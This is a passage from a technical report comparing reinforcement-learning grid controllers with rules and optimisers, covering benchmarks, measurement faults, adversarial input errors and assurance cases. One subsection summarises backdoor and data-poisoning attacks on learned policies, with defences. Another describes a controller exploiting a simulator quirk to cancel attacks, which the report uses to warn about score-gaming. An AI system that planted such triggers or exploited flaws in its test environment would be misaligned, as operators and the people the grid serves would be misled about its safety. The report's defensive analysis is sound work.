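from 4,000 partial runs. *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (2020) points out that engineers then do not have to find a suitable $q$. Splitting works best when trouble builds up gradually. It helps little if one switching action takes the grid from normal operation to collapse.

No sampling method corrects an error in the simulator. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator lacks a mechanism that would make the policy fail once a year. The expected failure rate on the real grid is then at least 0.05 a year, or one failure in 20 years, no matter how many simulated years pass without a failure. That is half of a limit of one failure in ten years, and 50 times a limit of one in 1,000 years. Engineers can lower the 5% by checking the simulator against recorded disturbances and live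 measurements, but not by running it for longer.

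## Comparing learned policies with rules and optimisation

A learned policy that passes these tests may still be the wrong choice, because a well-tuned rule or an optimiser might pass them too and would be easier to approve. Engineers have to run all three on the same test set to find out.

### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison gives every controller the same demand, weather, outages, operating limits, forecasts and time for each decision. The rule should be tuned as much as the learned policy, and the optimiser should be current and properly configured. Results should show cost and limit violations separately.

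Comparing a learned policy with a weak rule can make learning look much better than it is. In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) started from a competition entry whose rule acts only when a line exceeds 90% of its limit. The rule then simulates up to 208 topology actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted peak loading. They added 300 actions that keep the grid stable after the loss of a line, and made the rule restore the original layout once every line was below 80%. They gave a PPO agent the same actions and restoring step. They tested each controller on 24 scenarios with 30 random seeds, using a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and completing every scenario scores 80.

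| Controller | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original rule | 38.44 |
| Rule with N-1 actions | 41.88 |
| Rule with N-1 actions and restored layout | 48.90 |
| Learned agent with both | 49.12 |

The learned agent appeared 28% better than the original rule, but it beat the improved rule by 0.22 points, a difference indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.85). Scores also varied by four to five points between seeds, so a test with one seed could have put either controller well ahead. The learned agent's real advantage was faster decisions.

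### The L2RPN competitions

RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) in 2019 to draw machine-learning researchers into grid control. An agent runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The simulation ends when any load or generator loses its connection (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). A line trips if it stays overloaded too long, and the agent must wait before changing the same line or substation again. The simulator handles voltage and the balance between generation and load, so the competitions test little besides congestion management.

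| Competition | Substations | What the winner learned | What search and rules did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Which topology action to take (two winners) | Nothing in one entry; the other simulated its top choices |
| 2020, first | 36 | Target layouts for substations | A rule reconnected lines |
| 2020, second | 36 and 118 | A shortlist of actions | Simulation made the final choice, and a rule restored the layout |
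| 2021 | 36 | A shortlist, apparently from the 2020 winner's network | Rules handled routine steps, and simulation tested emergency actions |
| 2022 | 118 | A ranking of 2,000 topology actions | Simulation tested the best ones, and an optimiser set redispatch |
| 2023 | 118 | A ranking of a reduced set of actions | A convex optimiser set redispatch |

*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that learned agents scored highest in the first edition of the challenge, where other entries used expert systems and tree search. Every winning entry since has used learning, but only one of the 2019 winners relied on it alone, and that was on the smallest grid.

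Entries that chose their actions without learning often finished just behind the winners. One came second in the 118-substation track in 2020 by simulating 200 actions, and another came second in 2021 with a similar search. In 2022 the second- and third-placed entries both used no learning. The second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning but could not improve on its brute-force search.

The two leading designs of 2023 were nearly the same. Van der Sar and colleagues rank the LJN agent first and Artelys second, while Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) reports that the Artelys agent led the leaderboard. Both agents used learning and optimisation, so neither ranking is much use for comparing the two methods.

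### AlphaZero-style search

The 2022 winner adapted AlphaZero, which combines a policy network with a tree search. The search simulates sequences of actions, and at each branch it next tries the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average result of the action so far, $P$ the probability that the network gives it, $N$ the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ a constant. Take $c=1$ and 16 earlier trials. An action with $Q=0.6$, $P=0.1$ and seven trials gets 0.65. Another with $Q=0.5$, $P=0.5$ and nine trials gets 0.70, so the search tries it next even though its results have been worse. The actions that the search finally picks become training examples for the network.

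Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022) describe the winning agent in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* and test its parts on 52 weeks with ten seeds each. They used a handwritten formula instead of AlphaZero's second network, which estimates how good a state is, because the network needed more training and performed worse.

| Controller | Steps survived | Time per step | Average redispatch and curtailment |
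|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 19.2% | 9 ms | 0 |
| Network's first choice | 50.4% | 13 ms | 0 |
| Simulation of all 2,000 actions | 61.1% | 153 ms | 0 |
| Simulation of the network's top 25 | 65.3% | 34 ms | 0 |
| Redispatch optimiser alone | 74.5% | 31 ms | 988 MW |
| Network's top five plus redispatch | 82.1% | 53 ms | 396 MW |

In tests by Dorfer and colleagues, the network's first choice did worse than a brute-force search. Simulating its top 25 suggestions did better than the search in less than a quarter of the time, probably because the network had learned from longer sequences, while the search looked only one step ahead. The conventional redispatch optimiser kept the grid running longer than any of these methods. Combining it with the network did better still, and used 60% less redispatch and curtailment than the optimiser alone. Dorfer and colleagues did not test brute-force search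 combined with redispatch, so the results do not show how much of the final gain required the network.

The 2026 results on the 14-bus grid raise the same doubt. Zetto and colleagues achieved a 98.43% survival rate with a search that still learned from its own results. But when they removed the network's guidance from the search in a version with the original reward, it reached an average peak of 7,220 of 8,064 steps after 25 million training steps. The guided version reached 7,250 but needed far more training. They suggest that the "intelligence" may lie more in the search and the physics-based rules than in the learned policy.

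The PPO results also show how much a learned baseline depends on tuning. A basic PPO agent that controlled topology survived 40% of the time, and a version with better rewards and supporting rules survived 92%. If the search agent had been compared only with the basic version, most of its advantage would have come from that version's poor engineering.

### The AI4RealNet study

In November 2026, four researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam published a controller with no learned decision rule. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* describes their entry in the L2RPN AI4RealNet 2026 challenge, which uses a 118-bus grid with 186 lines and 62 generators. Each scenario lasts a week, and a simulated attacker disconnects lines in three regions.

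The controller works roughly as follows:

1. While every line is below 90% of its limit, reverse earlier redispatch and curtailment as far as the forecast allows.
2. Above 90%, simulate the next ten minutes without any action. If the predicted peak loading stays below 130%, make at most a preventive change to generators or batteries.
3. Otherwise, collect candidates: substation layouts from a library of 907, other layouts near the overloaded lines, a few line openings, and generator changes from a convex optimiser.
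4. Simulate each candidate for ten minutes, choose the one with the lowest cost, and add actions in other regions if they lower the cost further.

The main part of the cost is a handwritten formula:

$$\Psi=-\sum_\ell[1-\rho_\ell]_+^2+200\sum_\ell\big(1+\min(\kappa_\ell,3)\big)[\rho_\ell-1]_+^2$$

Here $\rho_\ell$ is the loading of line $\ell$, $\kappa_\ell$ is the number of consecutive steps it has been overloaded, and $[x]_+$ equals $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. A line at 60% loading lowers the cost by 0.16. A line at 105% adds 1.0 in its first overloaded step and 2.0 in its third, when it is about to trip.

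The controller completed 189 of 208 weeks in the final test, up from 184 in the validation round, but its score fell from 72.93 to 64.39, and the researchers have not found out why. In both rounds, 99% of decisions took less than 0.77 seconds and the slowest took 10.2 seconds, well within the five-minute step.

The researchers also switched off one component at a time in 764 local runs:

| Controller | Weeks completed |
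|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Without preparation for scheduled outages | 689 |
| Without opening lines to prevent attacks | 679 |
| Without the standard redispatch optimiser | 631 |
| No action | 152 |
| Reconnecting lines only | 92 |
| Standard redispatch optimiser alone | 70 |

The standard optimiser, a published program that uses a linear grid model, completed fewer weeks on its own than doing nothing did. Most of its failures came from generator changes that the plants could not carry out. The controller also uses the optimiser, but checks each of its proposals in a simulation. Removing the optimiser from the controller reduced the number of completed weeks more than removing any other component. Testing a learned agent only against the standalone optimiser would have wrongly suggested that optimisation does not work.

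Earlier versions of the controller included learned components in three places. A network that proposed extra actions produced no detectable improvement in the score. The best network for ranking actions only matched the handwritten formula, and a policy that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. The researchers also trained models to predict which actions would help the grid survive an outage 40 to 200 steps later. Given one action that led to survival and one that did not, the simpler models ranked them correctly 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

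The researchers limit this conclusion to the models they tried. They could also have missed a small benefit, because with 208 weeks and a completion rate near 90%, chance alone typically shifts the rate by about two percentage points. But a utility would need a larger benefit than that to justify approving and maintaining a neural network.

### Winning by cancelling the attacks

The controller prevents attacks by relying on a quirk of the benchmark, which cancels an attack in a region if any line the attacker could target there is already out of service. When loading is low enough, the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each region. In the 764 local runs, 62 attacks took place with this step and 2,378 without it, or about one every 12 weeks instead of three a week.

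Lightning can strike a region even when one of its lines is already out. On a real grid, the missing lines would leave less spare capacity for the next failure, and the controller does not simulate these disconnections before making them. The researchers acknowledge this and add that an attacker free to choose another target could exploit the lost redundancy. The disconnections account for a net 27 of the 706 completed weeks, so most of the controller's performance does not depend on them.

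The same quirk distorts the baselines. Doing nothing completed more weeks than a rule that only reconnects lines, partly because each reconnection exposed the region to attack again. The rule faced 3,513 attacks, compared with 1,226 for no action. The result therefore doesn't show that control rooms should leave tripped lines disconnected.

Optimising a simulated score can therefore reward exploiting flaws in the simulator. Here the researchers wrote the trick themselves and measured its effect. A reinforcement learning agent could find a similar one by trial and error, and inspecting its network would not reveal why it kept certain lines open. A pump simulator that ignores the wear from starting a pump might teach a policy to start one every five minutes. Engineers can test for such behaviour by changing the simulator's artificial rules one at a time, for example by letting a cancelled attack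 move to another line, and checking whether the score drops sharply.

### Voltage control: a simple rule to beat

On distribution feeders, learned controllers face a strong and very simple rival. In droop control, each inverter measures the voltage at its own connection and follows a fixed curve, supplying reactive power when the voltage is low and absorbing it when the voltage is high. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2021) compared it with an optimal power flow and several learned controllers, including MADDPG and a multi-agent version of PPO. In one of the tests, the results were:

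| Controller | Steps with all voltages in range | Voltages out of range | Losses (relative to droop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 32.1% | 18.2% | 0.62 |
| Droop control | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| Optimal power flow | 86.8% | 5.0% | 0.93 |
| MADDPG | 77.7% | 2.3% | 1.15 |
| Multi-agent PPO | 40.0% | 9.8% | 1.67 |

Droop control kept the voltages in range almost all the time, with lower losses than either learned controller. The optimiser had violations, although it should have had none with an accurate model and enough reactive power, so it may not have been a well-configured baseline.

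A better algorithm also cannot make up for missing equipment. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) compared a learned agent with droop control at a charging hub. Under mild loading, each controller cut the number of hours with low average voltage from 13 to 6. Under heavy loading, the number was 17 with either controller and with no control.

An optimiser can also learn from measurements in a limited sense, which matters because learning is often said to be useful when the grid model is poor. *Online Feedback Optimization of Energy Storage to Smooth Data Center Grid Impacts* (2026) describes a method that takes repeated steps towards the optimum and uses measured voltages in place of predicted ones. In the earlier solar farm example, a wrong sensitivity let the voltage rise 0.006 p.u. above its limit of 1.050. A feedback controller with the same wrong model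 would measure that excess and withdraw 0.006/0.005 = 1.2 Mvar, which brings the voltage down to 1.048. Repeated steps bring the voltage to the limit even though the controller's model still has the wrong sensitivity, but the voltage exceeds the limit on the way.

The newer methods differ in how well they limit those temporary violations. *A Data-Driven Real-Time Optimal Power Flow Algorithm Using Local Feedback* (2025) found that a trained controller came closer to the optimum than a common feedback optimiser and had much smaller violations, because the optimiser responds late, reacting to violations accumulated over time. But *Optimal Voltage Control Using Online Exponential Barrier Method* (2025) reduced the same optimiser's violations without a neural network, by using a penalty that rises steeply near the limit. This method worked with inaccurate models of a 56-bus feeder.

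*OpenG2G* (2026) compared droop control, PPO and feedback optimisation on simulated feeders with data centres, which can reduce their power use by processing fewer AI requests at once. Feedback optimisation controlled voltage best, especially on larger feeders. PPO let the data centres do more work on smaller feeders but caused more violations. Feedback optimisation had more information about the grid, which may explain part of its advantage.

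### What optimisation does well

Suppose a line carries 430 MW and has a limit of 400 MW. Moving 1 MW of generation away from plant A relieves the line by 0.5 MW and costs $20 an hour. For plant B, the relief is 0.3 MW and the cost $10. An optimal power flow would solve a larger version of

$$\min_{a,b\ge0}\ 20a+10b\quad\text{subject to}\quad 430-0.5a-0.3b\le400$$

and move 100 MW from plant B, at $1,000 an hour. Using plant A would cost $1,200.

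The line limit is written into the optimisation problem, so an engineer can check or change it without retraining anything. The solution also shows that this limit forces the redispatch and that one more megawatt of line capacity would save $33 an hour.

If an outage elsewhere reduces plant B's relief to 0.2 MW, the optimiser takes the new figure from the updated grid model and moves 60 MW from plant A instead. A policy that learned to move 100 MW from plant B would leave the line at 410 MW, unless its training had covered that outage.

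Model predictive control also plans ahead. In the earlier example of rising wind power, a controller with a 20-minute horizon and a worst-case forecast would have identified at 17:00 that the other plant had to start cutting its output. A long planning horizon is therefore not in itself a reason to use learning.

### What learning does well

Discrete choices are much harder for an optimiser. The 20 substations in the section on choosing policies have 10,220 options for a single change, so three changes in a row allow about a trillion sequences. Van der Sar and colleagues point out that many existing optimisers for this problem consider only a few substations, use a linear model that ignores voltage, or treat each moment separately. With a policy network, most of this search happens during training.

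The speed argument for learned policies is weaker in voltage control. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* makes the usual claim that the computing time of model-based methods grows exponentially with network size. That can happen when the optimiser has to choose tap positions and capacitor switch settings, but growth is usually far slower when all the controls are continuous, as with inverters.

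Speed matters most when each candidate action is slow to check. On the grid with 3,400 branches, where one N-1 check takes nearly six minutes, checking 2,000 candidates would take almost eight days. Checking five would take 28 minutes, or about three minutes on ten computers. A neural network that reliably includes a good action in its top five would therefore leave time for the full check between two decisions.

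### Hybrid designs

The usual hybrid gives that shortlisting job to a network and leaves the final choice to a simulation or an optimiser. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, train one network to predict the peak loading $\hat r(a)$ after each action and another to give each action a policy score $\ell(a)$. The controller keeps the actions with the lowest predicted loading and chooses among them with probabilities proportional to

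$$\exp\!\big(\ell(a)-w\,\hat r(a)\big)$$

where $w$ sets the weight of the prediction. With $w=10$ and equal policy scores, an action with a predicted peak of 95% is 2.7 times as likely as one with 105%.

On a 36-substation grid, this hybrid earned 94.6% of the reward of an exhaustive one-step search. It took 0.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 184 for the search, but this difference matters little when there are five minutes for each decision. On the 118-bus grid, the hybrid survived 435 steps on average, compared with 113 for plain PPO and 718 for a version of the LJN agent restricted to topology actions. Each test used only five weeks.

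A learned shortlist should also have to outperform one that takes little computation to produce. Engineers have long used outage factors to estimate how flows shift when a line opens. If a line carrying 200 MW opens and the factor for a neighbouring line is 0.3, the flow on the neighbouring line rises by 60 MW. The AI4RealNet controller uses this estimate, which needs no training, to choose which line openings to simulate.

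The 2022 winners later added a setting to their hybrid that lets operators choose the balance between its two methods, from 0 for redispatch only to 1 for topology actions only. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of this setting on the days with congestion in a simulated year.

| Setting | Congestion left | Switching, compared with topology only | Redispatch, compared with redispatch only |
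|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 3% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 85% | 3% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

Every mixture left less congestion than either method alone. The middle setting avoided about 80% of the redispatch and 43% of the switching.

Fuxjäger and colleagues then tested the topology-only plans by changing the wind after the agent had made them, either by 10% across the whole grid or by 25% in opposite directions in the east and west. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a few caused severe overloads. Those few would have passed a simulation based on the original forecast, so a hybrid should test its shortlist against several forecasts and drop any action that fails badly in any of them.

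## Handling faulty and tampered measurements

The tests in the previous section mostly gave every controller correct measurements. In service, rules, optimisers and learned policies all act on whatever data the SCADA system delivers, and some of that data is wrong.

### Ordinary faults

| Fault | What the controller receives | Why it is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stale value | The last good reading, repeated | A steady quantity looks the same |
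| Missing telemetry | A gap, a zero or a substitute value | Zero is normal for a line that is out of service |
| Wrong breaker position | "Closed" for an open breaker, or the reverse | The error enters the grid model itself |
| Sensor drift | Readings that move away from the truth over months | Each value is close to the one before |
| Failed state estimator | No new state, or an old one | The last solution may stay on the screen |

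Two such faults caused errors in conventional controllers in the same week of January 2019. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) traces the European event to frozen readings on four tie lines between Germany and Austria. The German load-frequency controller, the European counterpart of AGC, relied on those readings. If a frozen meter keeps showing 500 MW of exports after real exports have fallen to 300 MW, the controller calculates no shortfall and orders no extra generation. From 9 to 11 January, the frequency averaged 30 millihertz too low. When a routine evening dip coincided with this error, the frequency fell to 49.8 Hz, according to ENTSO-E's *Technical report on the January 2019 significant frequency deviations in Continental Europe* (2019). Reserves and contracted cuts in French industrial demand restored it.

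On 11 January 2019, a voltage connection failed at a power plant in Florida. The turbine's controller then measured only two-thirds of the real output and reacted to an imbalance that did not exist (NERC, *Oscillation Analysis Webinar*, 2019). Power swung back and forth across the eastern half of North America every four seconds. The swings lasted about 18 minutes, until the plant's operator took the unit out of service (NERC, *January 11 2019 Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance*, 2019).

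Whole systems can fail too. Loss of SCADA accounted for 30 of the 58 control-room software failures that utilities reported to NERC in 2020. From 2018 to 2020, the leading root cause of reported failures was management and organisation, a category that includes poorly planned changes. Installing a learned policy is also a change to the control system, so planning it poorly could cause similar failures.

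### One wrong breaker status

Suppose a wind farm exports 300 MW over two identical lines, each limited to 320 MW. The breaker on line 2 is open, but a faulty contact reports it as closed. Line 1 carries all 300 MW, or 94% of its limit.

The topology processor includes both lines in the model, and identical lines must carry the same flow $f$. With equally accurate meters on the wind farm and on each line, the state estimator minimises

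$$(300-2f)^2+(300-f)^2+(0-f)^2$$

and gets $f=150$. This fits the wind farm's meter exactly but differs from each line meter by 150 MW. If the bad-data analysis takes the breaker status as given, it may discard both line meters, which are correct. The remaining data then fits perfectly, and the control room's screens show both lines at 47%.

Operators had earlier curtailed the wind farm by 80 MW. The learned policy now proposes lifting the curtailment because both lines appear to have room. The safety filter simulates this change from the same state estimate, predicts 190 MW on each line (59% of its rating), and approves it. The flow on line 1 actually rises to 380 MW, or 119% of its rating.

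An N-1 check would have rejected the action, because losing either line would put 380 MW on the other. But the N-1 margin covers only one outage, and the hidden outage had already used it. Before the policy acted, the contingency analysis wrongly showed that the wind farm could lose a line and keep exporting, when losing line 1 would have cut it off completely.

The pattern of errors can help to distinguish a wrong switch status from a bad meter. *Modelling Power Network* (2017) shows that a wrong status leaves much larger mismatches at the two ends of the affected line than elsewhere. *A Convex Method of Generalized State Estimation using Circuit-theoretic Node-breaker Model* (2021) estimates breaker positions and the grid state together, which also helps to separate the two faults. Here, one wrong status explains both mismatches, while bad meters would explain them only if two failed at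 once.

Some wrong switch statuses cannot be detected from measurements. *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024) gives the example of two switches in series. While the first is open, the data are the same whether the second is open or closed. A wrong status for the second switch does no harm until a controller closes the first, assumes the line is back in service and disconnects a different line. A policy that takes several switching actions in a row should therefore wait for new readings to confirm each one.

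### Errors shared by the policy and the filter

In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026), a learned policy proposes generator commands, one check predicts line flows, and another simulates the frequency. If either check fails, a conventional controller takes over. Malik describes the safety of this filtered controller as independent of the policy's quality and training, which is an advantage, but the filter still depends on the measurements. All four components use measurements of the same grid state, so one bad reading can affect the proposal, both checks and the fallback.

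Let $p$ be the probability that bad data leads the policy to propose a dangerous action, and $q$ the probability that a filter with correct data misses it. If a share $\beta$ of the data errors also reaches the filter and blinds it, the probability that a dangerous action gets through is

$$P=p\,[\beta+(1-\beta)q]$$

With $p=0.001$ and $q=0.01$, a filter with fully separate data lets through one dangerous action in 100,000 decisions. With fully shared data, it lets through one in 1,000. If only 10% of the errors are shared, it lets through about one in 9,200, so even a small overlap removes most of the benefit of separate data.

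### Small errors in many inputs

A learned policy may also respond to measurement errors more strongly than a simple rule does. Suppose a droop controller changes reactive power by 600 Mvar per p.u. of voltage. If its meter is off by 0.002 p.u., the command is off by 1.2 Mvar.

A neural network might instead use 100 voltage readings, each with an effect of 60 Mvar per p.u. Independent random errors of 0.002 partly cancel, and their typical combined effect is

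$$60\times0.002\times\sqrt{100}=1.2\text{ Mvar}$$

If all the errors push the command in the same direction, they shift it by $60\times0.002\times100=12$ Mvar. A policy can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the errors. A real network is also nonlinear, so its sensitivity changes with the state of the grid.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a topology agent on the simulated 14-bus grid by altering the agent's inputs but not the grid itself. Random missing and wrong values, which lasted half an hour on average, usually left reward and survival time above 90% of normal, although the agent took more unnecessary actions. When a second learned program chose the disturbances, both fell below 30% of normal. A simpler search for harmful errors had little effect, so a utility that ran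 only that test would have wrongly judged the agent robust.

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) added worst-case errors of up to 0.1 p.u. to the measurements a voltage controller received on a 123-bus feeder. Over 50 simulated days, voltage violations rose from 650 to 5,437. These errors are large enough to make a bus at 1.00 p.u. appear to be at 0.90, so comparing neighbouring meters might well expose them.

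In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) found that realistic meter noise barely affected a controller tested on a model of a real German grid, with measurements from only 10% of the buses. The controller reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9% without noise and by 98.8% with it. Training on a model with line parameters typically wrong by about 5% lowered the reduction to 79.6% and raised the number of unresolved cases from 60 to 301. Hoppe and colleagues did not test wrong breaker positions, which can change the model far more.

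A policy that receives accurate measurements can still fail when the grid itself changes. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021), competition-winning agents lost more than 90% of their performance when a program chose which lines to disconnect. On the 118-bus grid, even random disconnections cut one agent's survival from 738 steps to 55.

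### Unfamiliar combinations

A faulty sensor can produce a combination of readings that was absent from the policy's training data, even when each reading is within its normal range. For example, if a failed sensor reports zero solar output at noon, the policy may receive midday voltages together with night-time generation. A neural network will still output a command, but its training gives little reason to trust that command. A capacitor rule that uses only voltage is unaffected by the false solar reading.

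*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* detects such cases by training several networks to predict the results of the policy's action and measuring how much they disagree. The full method compares distributions of results, but the idea also works with averages. If five networks predict average costs of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the variance of their predictions is 2. If they predict 60, 90, 100, 110 and 140, the mean is still 100 but the variance is 680, so an optimiser takes over.

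With eleven networks and a threshold that caught 95% of unusual days, the method also flagged 5.8% of normal days, or about 21 a year. Simpler statistical detectors distinguished unusual days from normal ones almost as well. But disagreement among the networks was a much better indicator of how badly the policy would perform. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, while the simpler detectors' scores had slightly negative correlations.

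Safety improved, but the optimiser had to take over in 75.8% of the test episodes. This removed 94.0% of the policy's excess constraint cost in critical states. With a looser threshold, the optimiser took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess. The tests concentrated on unusual conditions, so it should take over less often in normal operation. The optimiser can help when grid conditions are unfamiliar, but it uses the same state as the policy, so if a false reading caused the alarm, the optimiser receives that reading too.

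### Protecting the training data and the model file

Anyone who can alter a policy's training data can plant a fault that appears only under particular conditions. *SleeperNets* (2024) reports doing this outside grid control by altering less than 0.05% of the training data. In five years of five-minute SCADA records, 0.05% would be about 260 entries. Random tests would probably miss the fault because they might never produce the conditions that trigger it. Thousands of simulated years without a failure are therefore only weak evidence that nobody has deliberately tampered with the training data.

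*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) advises developers to isolate their training systems. A utility should also keep a read-only copy of the data, record who changed it, and control changes to the simulator and reward code just as strictly. Engineers could then retrain the policy from a known starting point if they suspect tampering.

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes tampering that takes place after training, so the finished policy needs protection as well. A digital signature lets the control system reject a policy file that has changed since approval. The signature should also cover the files that scale the inputs and match them to sensors, because swapping two voltage inputs can do as much harm as changing the policy itself. Engineers can also run a fixed set of recorded inputs through the installed policy each day and compare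 its outputs with those of the approved version. Neither check detects a fault that was already in the approved version.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to check readings for plausibility, flagging impossible values, sudden jumps, readings that have stopped changing, and disagreement between the two ends of a line. After 2019, European grid operators adopted practices for detecting frozen measurements and began comparing data with one another, according to ENTSO-E. The main drawback is false alarms. With 10,000 readings checked every four seconds, even one false alarm per million checks produces 216 a day. Remote units that report only changes send nothing when the voltage is steady or when the link is broken, so they also need to send a regular signal that the link is working.

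A learned estimator can build in some of these checks. In *Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks* (2025), layers based on grid physics helped reject inconsistent readings. But the method assumes the grid's topology is known, so it does not address errors in reported breaker positions.

The filter is better protected if it has its own measurements. In the wind farm example, a protection relay could report the 300 MW on line 1 over a separate link. The filter would add the proposed 80 MW and reject the action without using the state estimate. The utility pays for the extra sensors and links, and needs a rule for when readings disagree. Acting on the higher of two loading readings is cautious, but a fault in either sensor can then block the policy. A third sensor would allow a majority vote.

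Rate limits give operators time to find a mistake. If the wind farm could raise its output by only 10 MW every five minutes, line 1 would exceed its limit ten minutes after the first command instead of at once. But if both lines really were in service, lifting the whole curtailment would take more than half an hour. Urgent corrections need a higher rate limit, which would also let commands based on false data take effect faster.

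Training with disturbed inputs can work well against the disturbances it includes. In Chung and Zhang's study, it cut violations under the worst-case errors to zero without reducing performance on correct data, but the policy operated its equipment about 40% more often under a different type of disturbance. A policy trained only on weaker disturbances still had 257 violations under the stronger ones. This training cannot restore missing information. If the inputs are identical whether line 2 is open or closed, the policy cannot choose correctly for both.

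The last defence is to return to the approved rule, which should use different data if possible. For example, a capacitor bank's local voltage relay can keep working when SCADA and the state estimator fail. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a switch that predicts which states a system could soon reach and hands control to a safety controller if any is unsafe. On a grid, that prediction would start from measurements, so the switch should also respond to stale or missing data. Holding the last setpoint is reasonable for a few minutes, but control-room software outages typically last an hour, which is long enough for demand to change substantially.

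### How exposed are rules and optimisers?

Existing controllers have many of the same weaknesses. An optimal power flow given the wrong breaker status would also have lifted the wind farm's curtailment. Chung and Zhang note that conventional voltage optimisers depend critically on accurate state estimation. A local rule uses only its own meter, so it is less exposed to errors elsewhere, but it has no other readings to check that meter against.

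*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) compared model predictive control with two learned policies for voltage control on a 39-bus grid. One policy used PPO and the other used A2C, another common algorithm. The study limited input errors to 5%. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Correct inputs | Random errors | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|
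| Model predictive control | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

With correct inputs, A2C matched model predictive control. With harmful errors in the inputs, reward fell by 6.8 points for A2C, 12.5 for PPO and 1.0 for model predictive control. The researchers used one method to search for harmful errors and standard training, so the gap could differ with a better search or with policies trained on disturbed inputs. But the result suggests that a learned policy needs stronger protection than an optimiser that uses the same telemetry.

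Better breaker data, frozen-value alarms and independent line measurements would help any of these controllers. A learned policy adds the costs of testing its network's sensitivity, isolating its training and checking its model file. For a pump schedule that saves $2,000 a year, those added costs alone could exceed the savings.

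## Building the assurance case and obtaining approval

A utility that still wants to use a learned controller after testing must convince people who did not build the controller that it is safe. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from one claim, lists the hazards that could make the claim false, and gives an argument, evidence and remaining doubts for each. Test reports alone are not enough, because a reviewer cannot tell from them which result addresses which hazard.

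### A case for one feeder

Suppose a controller sets the target voltage of one substation transformer every five minutes to reduce energy use. On the coldest evenings, the lowest customer voltage on the feeder is 0.03 p.u. below the substation's. On sunny days, each megawatt of rooftop solar raises the highest customer voltage another 0.01 p.u. above the substation's. The feeder has 2.4 MW of solar, and the engineers allow for 3 MW.

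To keep every customer between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u., the substation voltage must stay between 0.98 and 1.02. The tap changer can miss its target by 0.004 and the meter can be wrong by 0.002, so the permitted targets run from 0.986 to 1.014. The engineers then write the claim:

*While the feeder has its normal layout, at most 3 MW of solar and at most 8 MW of load, the controller will push a customer's voltage outside 0.95–1.05 p.u. less than once in ten years on average.*

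If one of these conditions stops holding, the transformer returns to its old fixed target of 1.000, which is safe with up to 4.4 MW of solar. The conditions also mean that the case will expire in three years if customers add 0.2 MW of solar a year.

| Hazard | Argument | Evidence | Rests on | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy requests an unsafe target | The substation controller cuts every target to 0.986–1.014 | Tests of the installed device, and a feeder study checked against smart meters | Filter | The study may have missed an extreme customer |
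| The policy wears out the tap changer | The controller allows 12 target changes a day | A test with alternating requests | Filter | The wear limit comes from the manufacturer |
| The policy receives false data | The band is fixed and uses no live data | Tests with deliberately false readings | Filter | The targets may still waste energy |
| The policy or its data link stops | A timer restores the old target after ten minutes | Tests that disconnect the link | Fallback | One software fault could stop both the timer and the band |
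| A crew moves customers from a neighbouring feeder | The crew calls the control room, which restores the old target | Switching logs and drills | People and fallback | A crew may forget to call |

No safety argument in the table depends on the policy, which supports only the separate claim that the controller saves energy. Engineers can check this by replacing the policy with a random number generator in the simulator. If random targets confined to the same band also keep every customer within limits, the safety argument is independent of the learning.

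Such a clean separation isn't always possible. With a topology adviser, a contingency analysis can reject bad suggestions, but only the policy can supply a good one within the operator's 15 minutes. The claim that it will do so needs statistical evidence about the policy itself.

Putting rough numbers on the doubts shows where more work would help. Suppose crews move customers onto the feeder six times a year, forget to call once in 100 times, and cause a violation in a fifth of those cases. The expected rate is

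$$6\times0.01\times0.2=0.012\text{ violations a year}$$

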